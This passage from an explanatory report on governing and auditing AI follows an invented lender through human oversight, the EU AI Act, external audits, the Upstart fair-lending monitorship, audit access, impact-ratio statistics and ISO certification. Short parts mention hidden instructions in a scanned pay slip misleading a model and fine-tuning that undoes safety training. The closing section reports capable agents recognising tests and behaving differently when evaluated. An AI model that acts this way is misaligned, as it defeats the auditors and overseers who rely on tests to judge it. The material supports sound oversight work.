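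Green's objection is persuasive where a person reviews decisions one by one and the system is better at the task than the reviewer. It is weaker where an employee suspends the system because complaints have tripled, since that employee does not have to outperform the model on any single loan. Green also wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. The lender's board could make it a rule not to approve a mandate that depends on human review until a trial shows that the reviewers catch mistakes.

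### From operators to directors

These findings apply directly to the lender's loan officers but only loosely to its directors. Participants in the 2024 analysis included doctors, students and people hired online, who worked on tasks that researchers could score. Directors work as a group from summaries and rarely see individual cases. Many of their decisions, such as whether to accept a 4% default rate, have no correct answer.

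Learned carelessness probably carries over from operators to directors. Directors who have read clean reports for three years have the same reason to stop reading closely as an operator whose machine has never failed. They also get less practice, with perhaps four chances a year to notice something wrong. Anchoring, in which a first figure pulls later judgments towards it, is another likely problem. Sterz and colleagues report that a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to consider the defendant dangerous. A board that sees management's proposed default limit before discussing its own may also be drawn towards it. One remedy for operators is to decide before they see the machine's answer. Directors could likewise write down the limit they would choose before they open the proposal.

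Unlike an operator with seconds to respond, a board can take a week over a question, call in an expert and hear from someone who disagrees. Nobody has yet tested boards the way researchers have tested operators, so how much this helps is a guess.

### Article 14 and the overseer in name only

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The lender's system would therefore fall under the Act if it assessed applicants in the EU.

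Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
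- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company that uses the AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company has reason to think that the system presents certain serious risks, it must suspend its use and inform the authorities without undue delay. Financial institutions meet the duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

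None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for credit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by product-safety law, such as those in some medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. If a private company's system is already in use on the relevant date, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could therefore run its present model for years without meeting Article 14.

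Sterz and colleagues examined a nearly final draft of Article 14 and found three of their four conditions in it, but little about intentions. They also thought it too vague to determine whether oversight is effective in a particular case. The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is especially weak, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. Although Article 14 gives directors no role, their part is to make sure the company appoints suitable overseers and gives them the authority to act.

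A company can satisfy rules like these on paper by naming an overseer who can do very little. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame when the system fails. A loan officer who signs off hundreds of files an hour is in this position.

Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only for what they can influence, understand and choose, so on their account blaming that officer is a mistake. People in this position seem to feel the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about overseeing a drone that crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. An overseer who feels this way may have less reason to stay alert.

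Directors can check whether the people assigned to oversee an AI system really do so by asking how often each one has overruled or suspended it in the past year, and what happened to them afterwards. They can also have internal auditors add 50 faulty applications to the overseers' queue, with safeguards so that no money is paid out. If the overseers catch only five, the directors should change the job before a real fault gets through and the company can blame the overseers for missing it.

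## What can an external auditor add where a board cannot oversee?

The internal auditors who plant those faulty applications work for the lender, and so do the people they are testing. An applicant whom the system refused has little reason to trust their findings and will probably never see them. The argument for bringing in an outsider has five steps:

1. The system's decisions affect people outside the company.
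2. Directors lack the skill, time or access to check those decisions.
3. The managers who run the system have reason to report favourably on it.
4. A skilled outsider with access can check the system against stated criteria.
5. The law should therefore require an independent audit.

### Where the idea came from

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier proposed a new profession of "algorithmists" in *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences that no human can understand*, an extract from their 2013 book *Big Data*. They worried that predictions drawn from huge datasets would become too complex for anyone to trace. Internal algorithmists would work for a company, vet its analyses before launch and hear complaints from people its predictions had harmed. External algorithmists would review predictions when a court or regulator ordered it, or when a company hired them. Someone refused a loan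 could consult one, much as people consult lawyers. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier hoped that the profession would regulate itself and prevent more intrusive rules.

Accountants soon asked whether they could do this work. UWCISA's *Auditing the Algorithm* (2014), a blog post from a Canadian research centre on information systems, noted that accounting firms already audited the companies that issue digital security certificates. The accountants were not cryptographers but could check those companies against a technical standard. The post suggested that accountants and algorithmists write a similar standard for algorithms. It left open how to define a "wrong" decision and how many wrong decisions would matter.

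The *Harvard Business Review* article *Why We Need to Audit Algorithms* (2018) argues that society has to choose between competing standards of fairness through its elected representatives and regulators, and that auditors should do the more routine job of checking whether a system conforms. It discusses a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people had received medium or high risk scores more often than white people. Yet a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Researchers later showed that a program generally can't satisfy both standards at once.

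*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines the conditions under which auditors work. It compares 13 existing audit schemes, in fields from organic food to nursing homes, and reviews research on what makes audits effective. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. Much depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after the audit. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes Raji's earlier proposal for a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, a board to oversee auditors and a legal right of access for certified auditors.

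### How well the premises hold up

The lender refuses about 4,000 people a day, and these outsiders cannot vote against its directors or sell its shares in protest. Software that forecasts how much printer paper a company will need affects hardly anyone outside the company. The argument therefore supports auditing systems that make serious decisions about people, rather than auditing all AI.

The lender's directors lack the time to check its decisions, and most lack the skill. They need expert help, but an employee could provide it, so the board could hire a technical adviser or strengthen internal audit.

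The better reason to use an external auditor is that managers want a favorable report. The lender's head of lending can choose the more optimistic forecasting model and so mislead the board without lying. Raji and colleagues add that internal auditors tend to look for whatever worries regulators and customers. A company that makes policing software will attend to the concerns of the police who buy it before those of the people they police.

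External auditors can have the same weakness. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an outside audit that reviewed its documentation for only one assessment and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may be no different in practice from an internal one when the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards.

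### A real lender and its auditor

Upstart, an American company that uses AI models to assess consumer loan applications, is the closest real counterpart to the invented lender. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's use of education data led to higher prices for people who had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model.

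The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) gave Upstart's auditor, Relman Colfax, considerable power. Relman Colfax chose the tests after consulting both sides and had the final say over its reports. Upstart paid the auditor's fee, which was capped at $1.75 million and could not depend on the findings.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) shows what a skilled external auditor with access can learn. The firm looked for close proxies, which are variables that help a model predict default solely or largely because they correlate with a characteristic such as race, and found no quantitative evidence of any. But it found that the model approved Black applicants less often, by a margin large enough to warrant a search for alternatives, and it identified another model that would probably have been workable and reduced the gap. Its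 method could not rule out proxies that arise when a model combines several variables that are not proxies on their own.

Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations but rejected a crucial one about how accurate a fairer model must be before a lender should adopt it. Suppose the invented lender's model is 80% accurate, give or take one percentage point, and a fairer model scores 79.5%. Relman Colfax would say the two perform comparably because the difference is within the margin of uncertainty. Upstart argued that this approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate. Relman Colfax was not persuaded, though it accepted that a court might demand equal measured performance. It warned that lenders who insist on exact equality may rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model.

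The agreement required Upstart to implement the recommendations, but almost the only remedy for a breach was to end the agreement. The two organisations would then regain the right to sue Upstart for discrimination, which they had given up while the agreement was in force. They could not ask a court to enforce a recommendation, though any party could ask one to enforce confidentiality.

The premises therefore hold for a lender like Upstart, but they do not establish that the law should require an audit. An audit also has to be worth its cost, and somebody has to be able to act on it. The invented lender makes 7.3 million decisions over two years, so a $1.75 million audit would add about 24 cents to the cost of each. A lender that decides 100 applications a day would pay about $24 per decision for the same audit over the same period.

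Companies may also buy external audits of their AI systems voluntarily, as Jensen and Meckling predicted they would buy financial audits. But investors can put pressure on a secretive company by paying less for its shares, while applicants rejected by an AI system have no such leverage. The case for requiring audits is therefore strongest where a system can seriously harm people who lack that leverage.

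### How far the analogy with financial audit goes

*Algorithmic audits*, by the chartered accountant Rahman, traces modern financial audits to companies whose owners had no direct contact with the business and wanted assurance that managers' reports were accurate. Auditors spend weeks or months testing a sample of transactions and the controls behind them. They see records that the company would never publish, but the opinion they issue is usually less than two pages long. This arrangement is a good answer to companies that say they cannot admit auditors without exposing trade secrets.

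Algorithm auditors also lack an agreed equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, even the term "algorithmic audit" has no agreed definition. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators, concludes that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Existing law provides some of the missing standards. Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether a system violates a particular provision of anti-discrimination law instead of asking "Is there bias?" But auditors and companies can still disagree about how to apply the law to a model, as the dispute at Upstart shows.

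Materiality, the accounting principle that lets auditors ignore errors too small to mislead investors, is also hard to apply to algorithm audits. If the lender wrongly refuses 10 people a day, its error rate is only 0.1%, but each of them has lost a loan. Two errors in a set of accounts may cancel out, but wrongly approving one applicant does not help another who was wrongly refused.

Algorithms also change between audits. Last year's accounts describe a period that has ended, but the DRCF notes that companies update some models weekly or even daily. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Upstart, for example, updated its model before Relman Colfax had finished its analyses, so the firm could no longer recommend the specific alternative it had found. It instead advised Upstart to apply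 the same tests to its newer models.

If the lender replaced its model every month, an auditor who tested one version a year would cover about 300,000 of that year's 3.65 million decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

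Financial audits mainly protect people who have money at stake, but an algorithm can harm people who have no connection with the company. Rahman explains that small non-profit organisations in New Zealand may choose a cheaper review with less assurance because less money is at risk. That reasoning does not apply to algorithms, since a small organisation's software can endanger someone's safety or life.

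### Can directors judge the auditor?

Directors who cannot judge the quality of a model may be no better at judging the quality of an audit. If so, hiring an auditor gives them another report they cannot evaluate. Auditors' expertise does not fully answer this objection, because experts can disagree about the same evidence. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code.

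But much of what makes an audit weak is visible to someone who cannot do the statistics.

| What directors can judge | What they can ask for | Warning sign at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of the versions, decisions and legal duties covered | The auditor tested the default forecasts but not the refusals |
| Access | Every request for records, and management's reply | The lending department chose which files the auditor saw |
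| Independence | Who appointed the auditor, and what else the auditor sells the company | The head of lending negotiated the scope |
| Repairs | Who must fix each fault, by when, and the result of a new test | Management marked a fault "resolved" without retesting |

Raji and colleagues describe an analysis that found PricewaterhouseCoopers' monitoring audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. A director could have discovered this screening by asking who chose the interviewees. Directors could also have understood the dispute at Upstart, because it was essentially about how much measured accuracy a lender should risk to treat applicants more equally.

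Directors still could not tell whether an auditor had chosen the right statistical test. A board can ask a second auditor to repeat part of the work, or test the auditor with planted faults, as it would test the lender's own staff. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. Until such a body exists, directors should put less trust in a clean report that no other expert has examined. Their legal protection for relying on an expert also depends on taking reasonable care in choosing one.

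### Who receives the report and who can act on it

An audit can serve the board, a regulator or the public, and each can do different things with the findings.

| Audit made for | Who reads the full report | What they can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Directors, usually through the audit committee | Order repairs, suspend the system or change its mandate | Directors keep a bad finding quiet |
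| A regulator | The agency's staff | Demand more records, order changes or bring a case, within the agency's powers | The agency lacks the staff or powers to respond |
| The public | Anyone, though companies often publish only a summary | Complain, sue, campaign or borrow elsewhere | The summary omits what applicants need to know |

Upstart and the two advocacy organisations received the full periodic reports. The public version could describe concerns and recommendations but had to omit Upstart's specific test results, so an applicant could learn that the model approved Black applicants less often, but not by how much.

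Publishing everything could also make managers less candid with auditors. Raji and colleagues favour limited disclosure, with a public register of audit summaries and fuller access for regulators. They note that the American body overseeing accounting firms does not publish certain defects if the firm fixes them within 12 months. The lender could adopt a similar rule for minor faults, but it should tell its regulator about suspected discrimination at once, because the lender would make another 3.65 million decisions during a year's delay.

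### Public inspectors and professional boards

A regulator could also inspect the system, as American health authorities do with nursing homes. Inspectors do not depend on the company for their fees and can often compel it to hand over records. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and found that they favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the lowest rates. For a time, the CFPB, the American consumer finance agency, required Upstart to give notice of significant changes to its model before making them and to submit the results of regular bias tests.

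Finding enough public inspectors is difficult. An American law on algorithms proposed in 2022 would have added only 75 staff to the agency that would enforce it. The DRCF describes reliance on private auditors as a weaker form of regulation that can cover more systems, and suggests using it to complement public inspection. At the lender, private auditors could do the regular testing, while public inspectors repeated some of it and investigated serious complaints.

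Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, two American law professors, would instead let companies hire a firm, which they call a board service provider, to act as the whole board. Most directors today are part-timers who must each find their own information and expertise. Henderson (2013), in *Boards-R-Us*, compares the current rules to a law that made every lawyer practise alone. A board service provider could employ full-time specialists in AI, finance and law, and its reputation would suffer if it did the job badly.

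In *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*, Stevelman and Haan (2019) welcome the prospect of full-time professionals but object that these professionals would owe their duties to the provider that employs them, not to the company they oversee. A provider might also serve two clients with competing interests, and a few large providers might come to dominate the market.

Even a very good provider would not replace an external auditor, because it would be responsible for the lending system and so would have its own reasons to want a favourable report. The board would also still be made up of people. Henderson told the University of Chicago Law School's *Replacing the Board* that providers "would be composed of human beings".

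### Liability and insurance when nobody is on the board

Armour and Eidenmüller expect software, rather than professional firms, to replace directors eventually. No one would then owe the duty of oversight. They consider the traditional case for requiring human directors weak, and propose controls that work from outside the company.

Armour and Eidenmüller would apply their permitted range of goals from the day a company registers, when its founders would declare that its software pursues a goal within that range. Officials would have no discretion to reject a company they disliked. But software can break the law while pursuing a permitted goal, so the proposal adds strict liability, which makes the company pay for unlawful harm even if nobody was careless. Armour and Eidenmüller place this liability on the company using the software, not the supplier, because they think the user can prevent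 harm most cheaply. That reasoning is less convincing for a lender that rents an AI agent whose training it does not control.

Strict liability achieves little if the company can't pay damages, which is why the insurance is compulsory. Suppose an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year that the lender's system will cause $20 million of harm. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher. If better controls halved the chance, the expected loss would fall by $100,000 a year, and the prospect of a lower premium would give the lender a reason to adopt them. An insurer might require an audit before lowering the premium.

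Armour and Eidenmüller also consider making shareholders pay for uncompensated harm in proportion to their holdings. If a company left $10 million of harm uncompensated, someone with 2% of its shares would owe $200,000. They prefer insurance because owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies. They also expect countries to compete for AI businesses by offering lax rules, at least at first.

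Insurance has become a less certain solution. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Liability and insurance also depend on victims making claims. A refused applicant rarely knows that the system treated a similar applicant more favourably, so someone still has to examine the decisions to find that kind of harm.

| Arrangement | Does it work without human directors? | Main weakness |
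|---|---|---|
| Audit for the board | No | Needs directors who will act on the findings |
| Audit for a regulator | Yes, if the regulator can stop the system | Findings may go out of date quickly |
| Direct public inspection | Yes, on the same condition | Too few inspectors |
| Board service provider | Only in form, since its staff are people | Conflicts between clients |
| Permitted range of goals | Yes | A permitted goal can still lead to unlawful acts |
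| Strict liability | Yes, if the company can pay | Victims must know they were harmed |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Insurers must be willing to cover the risk |
| Shareholder liability | Yes | Owners may be hard to find or unable to pay |

In a company without directors, an auditor would have to report to someone outside the company who could stop the software. A regulator is the obvious choice, but an insurer could also work. Armour and Eidenmüller suggest making registration depend on proof of insurance. If the company also had to stay insured after registration, an insurer could put it out of business by withdrawing cover after a bad audit.

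## How is an algorithm audit carried out?

Before an insurer withdraws cover or a board suspends a system because of a bad audit, it needs to know what the auditor examined and how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, define auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an organisation's or system's actions or properties, and reporting the results to those concerned. An audit starts with an agreement on what to examine and, if the auditor finds faults, ends with a check that the company has repaired them.

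### Agreeing criteria and scope

Audit criteria are the standards, laws or company commitments against which an auditor judges a system. At the lender, they come from the mandate and anti-discrimination law. The mandate requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8, but its wording is too vague to test because it does not specify a period or whether the limit applies to each type of loan separately. Suppose the auditor and the audit committee agree to apply it to each type of loan, month by month.

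Before anyone sees a result, the auditors should write down which types of loan and which months they will average together. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, which scientists call pre-registration. Without it, a manager whose system failed the test on car loans in March could propose averaging that result with the results for personal loans or for April.

Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed rules, from risk audits, which look more openly for what could go wrong. A compliance audit of the lender would check the five terms of its mandate, but might miss an agent splitting a $60,000 request into two loans. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance audits alone cannot give adequate assurance about large language models, because the models have so many uses and settled standards for them did not yet exist. A scoring model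 with one job is easier to check against rules, but its auditor still needs the right to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up.

### The company, the model and its use

The scope also has to specify which layer of the system the auditor will examine. Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit for language models:

- a governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its procedures, records and division of responsibilities;
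- a model audit tests the model's abilities and weaknesses before anyone adapts it to a particular job;
- an application audit examines a product built on the model, including whether its purpose is lawful and how its results affect people.

If the lender rents an AI agent, each type of audit could find a different fault. A governance audit might find that the developer releases updates without repeating its safety tests. A model audit might find that instructions hidden in a scanned pay slip can mislead the model. Only an application audit would show that the agent approves one group of this lender's applicants less often than another. A model audit can't determine whether that gap is unjust, because that depends on how the agent is used and on local law.

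Each auditor should pass its results to the next. If a model auditor reports trouble with scanned documents, the application auditor should test scanned pay slips. Records of wrongful refusals at the lender should also reach the developer.

Mökander and colleagues exclude companies that only build on someone else's model from governance audits, because auditing so many companies would be impractical. That exclusion is reasonable for a shop with a chatbot but a poor fit for the lender, whose head of lending earns a bonus on loan volume and can choose the forecasting model. The auditor should examine the lender's governance as well as its decisions.

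### Obtaining access

What an auditor can find depends heavily on the access the company grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares three main kinds of access: black-box, white-box and outside-the-box.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this might reveal at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone (black-box) | Submit applications and read the decisions | Applicants who differ only in postcode get different answers |
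| The model's internals (white-box) | Trace how the model reaches a decision, search for inputs that make it fail, and retrain a copy | The model has worked out applicants' race from other details |
| Documents, data, code and staff (outside-the-box) | Check how people built, tested and changed the system | Engineers trained the model only on people whom the lender had approved |

Querying a system can prove that it has a fault, but rarely that it has none, because there are usually too many possible inputs to test. An application form with only 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and real forms are more complicated. Auditors therefore have to choose which cases to try, and their choice affects what they find. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language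 model to explain its answers doesn't reliably solve these problems, because the reasons it gives often differ from the process that produced the answer.

Access to the model's internals makes the search more efficient. Software can use gradients, which measure how a small change in an input would alter the output, to look systematically for inputs that cause failures. An auditor can also examine what information the model has extracted. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no statistical test of the model's internal state can distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. A similar test at the lender could look for traces of race. If it found them, the auditor would still have to test whether removing them changed the approvals,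 because their presence would not prove that the model uses race in its decisions.

Retraining a copy of a model can reveal abilities that its developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which retraining a language model on a small number of harmful examples undid most of its safety training. This test matters more for an agent that can send messages and move money than for a model that only predicts defaults.

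An auditor can use documents and data to find the cause of a fault that tests only detect. For example, a model trained only on a lender's past borrowers may forecast poorly for the kinds of applicants the lender used to reject. The auditor could quickly learn this from the training records, but if they only queried the model, they would see just a pattern of refusals.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, because queries supply concrete evidence about the actual system, work with any type of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. For the lender, that depends on the claim the audit has to support. Logged decisions and queries are enough to measure a gap in approvals, but explaining the gap, or giving strong assurance that a fault will not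 occur, requires internal access and documents.

Companies often object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors test the model through an interface that never releases it, or work under confidentiality agreements in a secure room on the company's premises. On-site inspection has a precedent in international inspectors' visits to nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since rival developers regularly recruit them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, and the report should record the refusal.

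### Reading the records and interviewing staff

Auditors usually benefit from reading the company's records before testing, because the records suggest where to look. For example, if a lender's engineers found that its model forecasts badly for self-employed people, the auditor can test more applications from that group.

For a governance audit, Mökander and colleagues want auditors to review the company's management structures, compile a chronological record of the system's development, and map who is responsible for what. The lender's auditor might pick the last five model updates and ask to see the approval for each. If the lender's policy requires the risk team to approve every update and two have no approval, the control has failed, even if both updates work well.

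A complete set of signatures doesn't prove that each update was reviewed carefully. Interviews might reveal that the risk team had ten minutes to review each update, or that nobody had ever rejected one. The auditor should speak to staff without their managers present.

### Testing for a gap in approvals

Before testing a system, the auditor has to confirm that it is the one making real decisions. At a lender, for example, the auditor can resubmit 1,000 logged loan applications to the scoring model and compare its outputs with the log. Unexplained differences would suggest that the lender has supplied a different version.

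Suppose the auditor then takes one month's car-loan applications and draws 5,000 at random from each of two groups. The system approved 3,000 from group A, the group with the highest approval rate, and 2,250 from group B.

*approval rates: 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 60% and 2,250 ÷ 5,000 = 45%*

*impact ratio = 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75*

A different random sample would give a slightly different ratio, so the auditor also calculates a 95% interval. If many auditors drew samples and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. A common method starts with the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

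*standard error = √[(1 − 0.60) ÷ 3,000 + (1 − 0.45) ÷ 2,250] ≈ 0.0194*

*95% interval = 0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.0194) ≈ 0.72 to 0.78*

The whole interval lies below 0.8, so the auditor can report a breach of the mandate with some confidence.

With only 200 applications from each group, 120 approvals in group A and 90 in group B would give the same rates and the same ratio of 0.75. But the confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.91, so the auditor could not say whether the lender meets the 0.8 limit. Reporting "We found no statistically significant breach" would be true but badly misleading. The auditor should call the result inconclusive and ask for more applications. If the rates stayed the same, about 1,750 from each group would be enough to establish the breach.

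The interval accounts only for random sampling error. For most consumer loans, US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about their race, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Mistakes in those estimates can distort the ratio, and a larger sample does not remove those mistakes.

The 0.8 limit comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidance, which generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's bias audits of hiring software also use impact ratios. For the lender, 0.8 is a term of the mandate, not the legal test for lending discrimination, so a ratio above or below 0.8 does not show whether the lender obeyed the law.

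The ratio can also hide a large difference in refusals. If the system approved 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio would be 0.84, which is within the limit, but the system would refuse the second group four times as often.

### Weighing the evidence

The auditor now has to find out why the gap exists. Group B's applicants may have lower incomes or larger debts. The auditor can compare applicants with similar finances, check whether the model overestimates defaults in group B, and look for another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap, as Relman Colfax did at Upstart. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way, so these checks are worth doing even when the ratio is above 0.8.

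Different kinds of evidence may conflict. Suppose the lender's monthly report gave a ratio of 0.83 for the same car loans. The auditor should repeat the lender's calculation from the original records. The lender's staff may have left out applicants who withdrew, or counted an offer of a smaller loan than the applicant wanted as an approval. If so, the dispute is about the criteria, and the terms both sides agreed to at the start should settle it.

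Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft report and respond to its findings, and keep those responses on record. They also want the auditor to document the work well enough for another auditor to repeat it. Both practices protect the company from a careless auditor, and the documentation also makes it harder for an auditor to soften a finding undetected.

### Stating a conclusion and its level of assurance

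An auditor's report should state what the auditor examined and left out, the conclusion, the reasoning behind it, and the level of assurance. Assurance is how much confidence the conclusion is meant to give readers. Auditors in other fields commonly distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance, which requires stronger evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI, and give very rough cost estimates.

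| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months of queries, with some documents and interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to internals, more interviews, and repeats of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | Faults outside the sample, long-running concealment |
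| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring with full access to all models and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of highly capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

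The level of assurance describes how strongly the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the system is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A low-assurance audit can still be good work if the auditor claims no more than the evidence supports. After three weeks of queries, the lender's auditor might write that no pair of test applications revealed different treatment by postcode. With months to examine the records, the auditor might be able to write that the risk team had approved every update in the sample and that the lender's monthly figures were correct. A director who reads only "no significant problems found" could mistake one conclusion for the other.

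Parts of this scale have little relevance to a consumer lender, which is unlikely to be concealing a very large training run. But the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters to the lender's directors, because at AAL-1 the auditor largely takes management's statements on trust.

### Checking the repairs

If the lender replaces the car-loan model after the audit, the auditor should test the new one on fresh applications. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train their models on an auditor's test cases without permission.

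A repair can also be harder to confirm than the original fault. If the new model approved 60% of group A and 49.2% of group B, the ratio would be 0.82. With 5,000 applications from each group, the confidence interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.85, which still includes values below the 0.8 limit. The auditor would need about 10,700 applications from each group to show that the true ratio is above 0.8. A board that wants such proof should aim for a ratio well above the limit.

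The auditor also has to repeat the other tests. A new model that fixes one breach by narrowing the gap might cause another by raising expected defaults from 3.9% to 4.3%. Only the board should decide what to do if no available model meets both limits.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Many companies will be offered something that looks like an audit of their AI but covers only their procedures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO explains that the standard applies across the organisation rather than to the details of specific applications.

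Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore closest to a governance audit. The lender could hold a valid certificate even if its car loans had an impact ratio of 0.75. The certificate would still give directors some evidence that the lender has assigned responsibility for its AI and reviews its own procedures.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. ISO published it in July 2025 to add AI-specific requirements to its general rules for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Its listed contents include auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates.

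National accreditation bodies check the certifiers in turn. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that American, British and Dutch bodies had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. The market is still young: in September, an Australian company became one of four certifiers accredited for the standard by the body that serves Australia and New Zealand (Lagonsin, 2026). BSI reports that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with the standard, but this is much less than passing an audit, and BSI has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells certification.

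ISO/IEC 42001 has no special status under the EU's AI Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that in 2024 the EU's AI Office judged it not fully aligned with the Act. European standards bodies instead wrote EN 18286, which covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it became applicable on 14 October 2026. A company can use EN 18286 to show that it meets the Act's quality management rules, but the standard does not set a minimum level of fairness that an auditor could test loan decisions against.

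### How long a finding lasts

An audit finding holds for the version and conditions that the auditor tested. Replacing the model can make the finding out of date, and so can smaller changes. If a lender lowers its cut-off for predicted default risk from 8% to 6%, its approval rates will change even though the model has not. An agent may behave differently after someone edits its instructions or gives it a new tool. The mix of applicants can also change, for example when a competing lender closes.

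Periodic audits examine a system at intervals, so they miss faults that appear and disappear between audits. Continuous audits monitor the system as it runs. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining the two. For example, the lender's auditor might review governance once a year, test every new model before release, and calculate approval rates automatically every day.

Continuous auditing has its own weaknesses. If the lender receives 200 car-loan applications a day from each group, one day's figures would produce a wide interval of 0.62 to 0.91, so even a true ratio of 0.75 would take about nine days of data to establish. An automatic check can also track only the measures somebody has thought of, and it can't reveal why nobody rejected a bad update, which an auditor could learn by asking an analyst. The lender therefore needs both kinds of audit. Some leading AI developers have gone further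 and let outside assessors work inside the company.

### When the system recognises the test

A scoring model gives the same answer to the same application whether or not an auditor sent it, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* could describe query results as guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. This guarantee does not extend to capable AI agents, which can often tell from the details of a task that they are being tested and could behave differently as a result.

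*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that the most capable models behave differently depending on the context in which they are measured. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The models' behaviour appeared to depend more on what they took the test to be measuring than on whether they knew it was a test. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in a test, or correct for the difference with a fixed margin.

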